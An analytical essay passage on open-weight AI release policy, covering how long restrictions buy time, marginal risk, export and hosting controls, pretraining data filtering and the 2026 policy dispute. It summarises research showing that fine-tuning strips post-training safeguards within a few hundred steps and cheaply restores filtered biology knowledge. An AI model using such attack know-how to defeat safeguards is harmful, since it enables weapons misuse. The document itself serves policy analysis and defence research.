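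*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts this kind of preparation into three types. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage afterwards. A website facing a campaign of machine-written abuse could avoid some of it by limiting new accounts, defend its users with filters, and remedy some of the remaining harm by removing posts quickly and helping victims report threats to the police. None of these measures requires knowing which model wrote the posts or what it cost to train.

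The buffer for toxic GPT-2-class models ended years ago, because OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 in 2019, when fine-tuning it was already cheap. Restricting such models now would give no extra time to prepare, so adaptation is the only part of Toner's advice that still applies to them.

More capable models have only a short buffer. According to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. That is enough time to fix a known flaw in a web browser, but far too little to replace old control systems in power stations or develop a new kind of vaccine. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

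This buffer is so short because other well-funded developers train comparable models and publish them. Falling costs don't explain it, since even if costs fall 2.5-fold a year, a $100 million run would still cost about $60 million after seven months. A limit on release could lengthen the buffer considerably if those developers all complied.

Falling costs make it less likely that every developer will withhold a dangerous model, because more developers have to comply. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 29 organisations that had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. If 29 developers each had a 95% chance of withholding a dangerous model, and decided independently, the chance that all of them would withhold it would be 23%. With five developers it would be 77%. Developers do influence each other, as they did in 2019 when staged releases were briefly popular, but the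 delay ends if even one of them releases such a model.

### Marginal risk when prices are falling

Under Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk framework, an assessor identifies a threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and then looks for evidence of any risk an open model adds. Finally, the assessor considers how easily people could defend against the added risk and states the remaining uncertainties.

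The price formula allows a rough estimate of the harm added by publishing a model. Publication lets people use the model earlier than they otherwise could, so the added harm is approximately the harm per year multiplied by the years gained. Publishing a toxic GPT-2-class model saves a person with $50 little more than the few days needed to train one. A person with $100 would have to wait at least 15 years for the price of training a GPT-4-class model to fall from its initial $100 million to $100. By this estimate, publishing the first such model adds a great deal of risk.

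The second release of an equivalent model adds much less harm than the first. If a rival will publish an equivalent in six months, a developer who releases first brings the harm forward by only those six months. Every developer can make this argument about its rivals, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but none of them knows what its rivals will do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and OpenAI's gpt-oss researchers warned that small additions can also accumulate. If ten releases in a row were each 5% better than the best existing open model, the last would be 63% better than the best open model at the start, even though an assessor might have approved each one.

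Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, faced this question when it published its Inkling models in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says it is "important but not sufficient" to find that a model doesn't extend the dangerous abilities of existing open models. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing abilities easier to misuse. Four outside organisations tested the model before release, and the company fine-tuned it to find its worst-case behaviour. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

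The objection that small added risks accumulate has little force for toxic GPT-2-class models. Stronger models that will write abuse are already public, so releasing many more small ones brings nobody closer to a new kind of harm. The objection is much stronger for hacking and biology, where a series of small advances could eventually let a novice cause a disaster with an open model. Regulators would do better to judge models in those areas by what they can do, regardless of what is already available, and to judge other models by the risk they add.

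### Where control is still possible

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. There are five main places to intervene, and the price of training affects them differently.

| Control | Toxic model, $50 to train | Far more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding weights | Almost useless | Useful until another developer publishes an equivalent |
| Refusing to host | Reduces casual use | Useful, because few people can run the model themselves |
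| Restricting training text | Fails for public forums | Useful for rare expert knowledge |
| Checking who rents chips | Fails | Useful for very large training runs |
| Policing conduct | Works as well as before | Useful, but may come too late |

Governments have had little success with controls on files. Export controls on digital goods have fared far worse than those on physical ones, according to Sherman (2026) in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models ended after the company agreed to more safeguards. According to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), it was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. A restriction on a GPT-2-class model would face the same problem, because comparable models will always be available.

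Controls on hosting work better for large models than for small ones. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a capable open model can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Most people who want to use such a model will therefore go to a company that runs it and can cut them off. A model the size of the smallest GPT-2 runs on an old phone. If Hugging Face removes it, its maker can still send it to thousands of people through a chat group, though removal does keep it from people who would only have come across it by browsing.

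Restrictions on training text work better when the text is rare. Academics have already published millions of 4chan threads, and anyone can copy more from the site. Expert material on dangerous biology is much harder to assemble, so keeping it out of public collections could remain effective no matter how cheap chips become.

Cloud companies could check their customers' identities and watch for suspicious work, as banks do. Pilz and colleagues recommend this for large amounts of computing. The US government proposed rules that would have made American cloud companies report some foreign customers' training runs, but never put them into force. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department power over cloud services under export law, according to an analysis of the bill by IAPS, a Washington think tank.

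Any such scheme needs a minimum size for the training runs it covers. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 140 million chip-hours at the speed used in the earlier estimates, which a cloud company could hardly overlook. The June 2026 nanochat record took 13 chip-hours. A rule strict enough to catch a run that small would also apply to students' coursework, and the company would see only a short training job, without knowing whether the text came from 4chan or an encyclopedia. The trainer could also avoid cloud companies by working at home. At the speed of the gaming card Thomas used, a nanochat run that matches the largest GPT-2 would take about 27 days, if the model fitted in the card's memory. Toner, who sees some use for chip export controls against the largest developers, calls them useless for stopping someone from "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement".

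Khawam's claim therefore looks plausible for the most capable models, because controls on large chip clusters and on companies that run models for others can restrict them, but those controls do little to restrict a model that costs $50 to train.

Controlling how people use such a model is easier than controlling whether they have it. Kilcher's bots wrote about 15,000 posts in a day. On a website that allowed each account 50 posts a day, he would have needed 300 accounts, and getting them past a check on new accounts would have been far more trouble than training the model. Laws against threats and harassment also apply whatever the model cost. These measures have gaps, since many extremist sites want the abuse and police rarely trace anonymous insults, but cheaper training doesn't widen them. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, however, preventing its misuse is much better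 than punishing it afterwards.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Developers could publish weights more safely if the model had never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons.

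The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list and let through the 91.6% that contained fewer than two of them. A small language model then classified each of the rest as dangerous or ordinary biology. The stricter version skipped the second stage and dropped every document flagged in the first. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as training. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost about $8,600 at $3 per GPU-hour.

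The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology asked without a list of options to compare.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly weakened the best of those safeguards, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

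The attack took 17 hours on two H200s, which costs about $155 at September's rental prices, so an attacker could easily afford to continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues accept this and argue that finding good text to train on is harder. They used a research dataset that, together with its tests, had cost another team over $200,000, and that material was deliberately fairly harmless. Nobody knows how much dangerous text an attacker would need.

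A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. Filtered models answered well when each question came with a relevant scientific abstract. They did less well with a second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal response to dangerous subjects. None of the defences withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied text. The models were fairly weak, and the questions tested knowledge related to weapons, which is far less than the ability to make one.

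Filtering training data doesn't work for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered models. In their 4chan experiment, Li and colleagues likewise found that training on toxic text could make a model easier to detoxify. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the same difference between knowledge and toxicity as Rathi and Radford do, noting that a model can get precise knowledge only from the few documents that contain it.

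Filtering also can't affect people who train their own models, because they choose the text. They can include everything another developer removed, at no extra cost in the case of a forum model. Filtering is much more useful when training a comparable model is expensive. Publishing an unfiltered model lets anyone get its dangerous knowledge for the price of a download. If the published model is filtered, an attacker still has to collect the missing text and perhaps pay for a new pretraining run. The cost of that run will fall at the rates in the first table, so this protection will weaken unless the text stays hard to find.

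### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the American debate over open weights centered on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weights model nearly as capable as the best American ones. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many others signed, urged the government not to restrict open weights. The letter argues that open models lower prices, spread control over AI and let many people look for flaws. It concedes that developers can't control weights after release, but argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

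Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists. He wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, and to tighten chip controls and act against large-scale distillation. He disputes the letter's claim about defenders, arguing that a good enough model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute.

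The letter and Amodei both make assumptions about the balance between attack and defence, which nobody has measured well. Amodei's proposal to test each model before release would at least produce evidence, but it would cost his smaller rivals proportionally more. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused him of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a British law firm, finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but agrees that restrictions may favour large companies, and doubts that such rules would stop sophisticated attackers. The industry proposals that Amodei welcomed would partly address the concern about smaller companies by exempting less capable models entirely.

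Thinking Machines Lab takes a position between the two. It regards safe open models as public goods but thinks publishing weights indiscriminately is unsafe. It proposes a modern staged release, in which a developer first offers monitored access, then fine-tuning on its own servers, and publishes the weights once the evidence supports it. This gives defenders a chance to work with a model before attackers can download it. As with GPT-2, the plan depends on competitors not publishing an equivalent first, and the company accepts that the stages have to move quickly.

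Business users mostly want to keep the access they have. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers to preserve open models, arguing that they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October by the Washington think tank CNAS, considers what restrictions would mean for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to use AI without depending on another country. Foreign customers faced this problem in June, when the US government restricted Anthropic's models and they lost access overnight. That couldn't have happened with a model on their own servers.

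Others want tighter limits on release. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the US government's review of advanced models should include open ones, and attributes their exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, go further and set out a legal framework for constraining dangerous AI research as well as releases. They recognise that restricting open release would be a prior restraint on speech. The best argument for tighter limits is that a government can reverse a mistaken decision to delay a safe model, but can't undo the release of a dangerous one.

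Hardly anyone in this dispute is asking for controls on a GPT-2-class model. The letter's signatories oppose restrictions in general, and the proposed tests are for models capable enough to help with hacking or weapons.

Control of those models depends largely on China, whose companies publish most of the strongest open weights. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open models. Webster thinks the Chinese government could stop such releases whenever it wanted and has so far judged the risk acceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, customers and investment, and officials are confident that they can control what people post inside China. Webster thinks a hacking threat to Chinese interests is more likely than political dissent to change their minds. While China allows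 these releases, an American rule against publishing a capable model will delay the spread of its capabilities only until a Chinese company publishes an equally good one.
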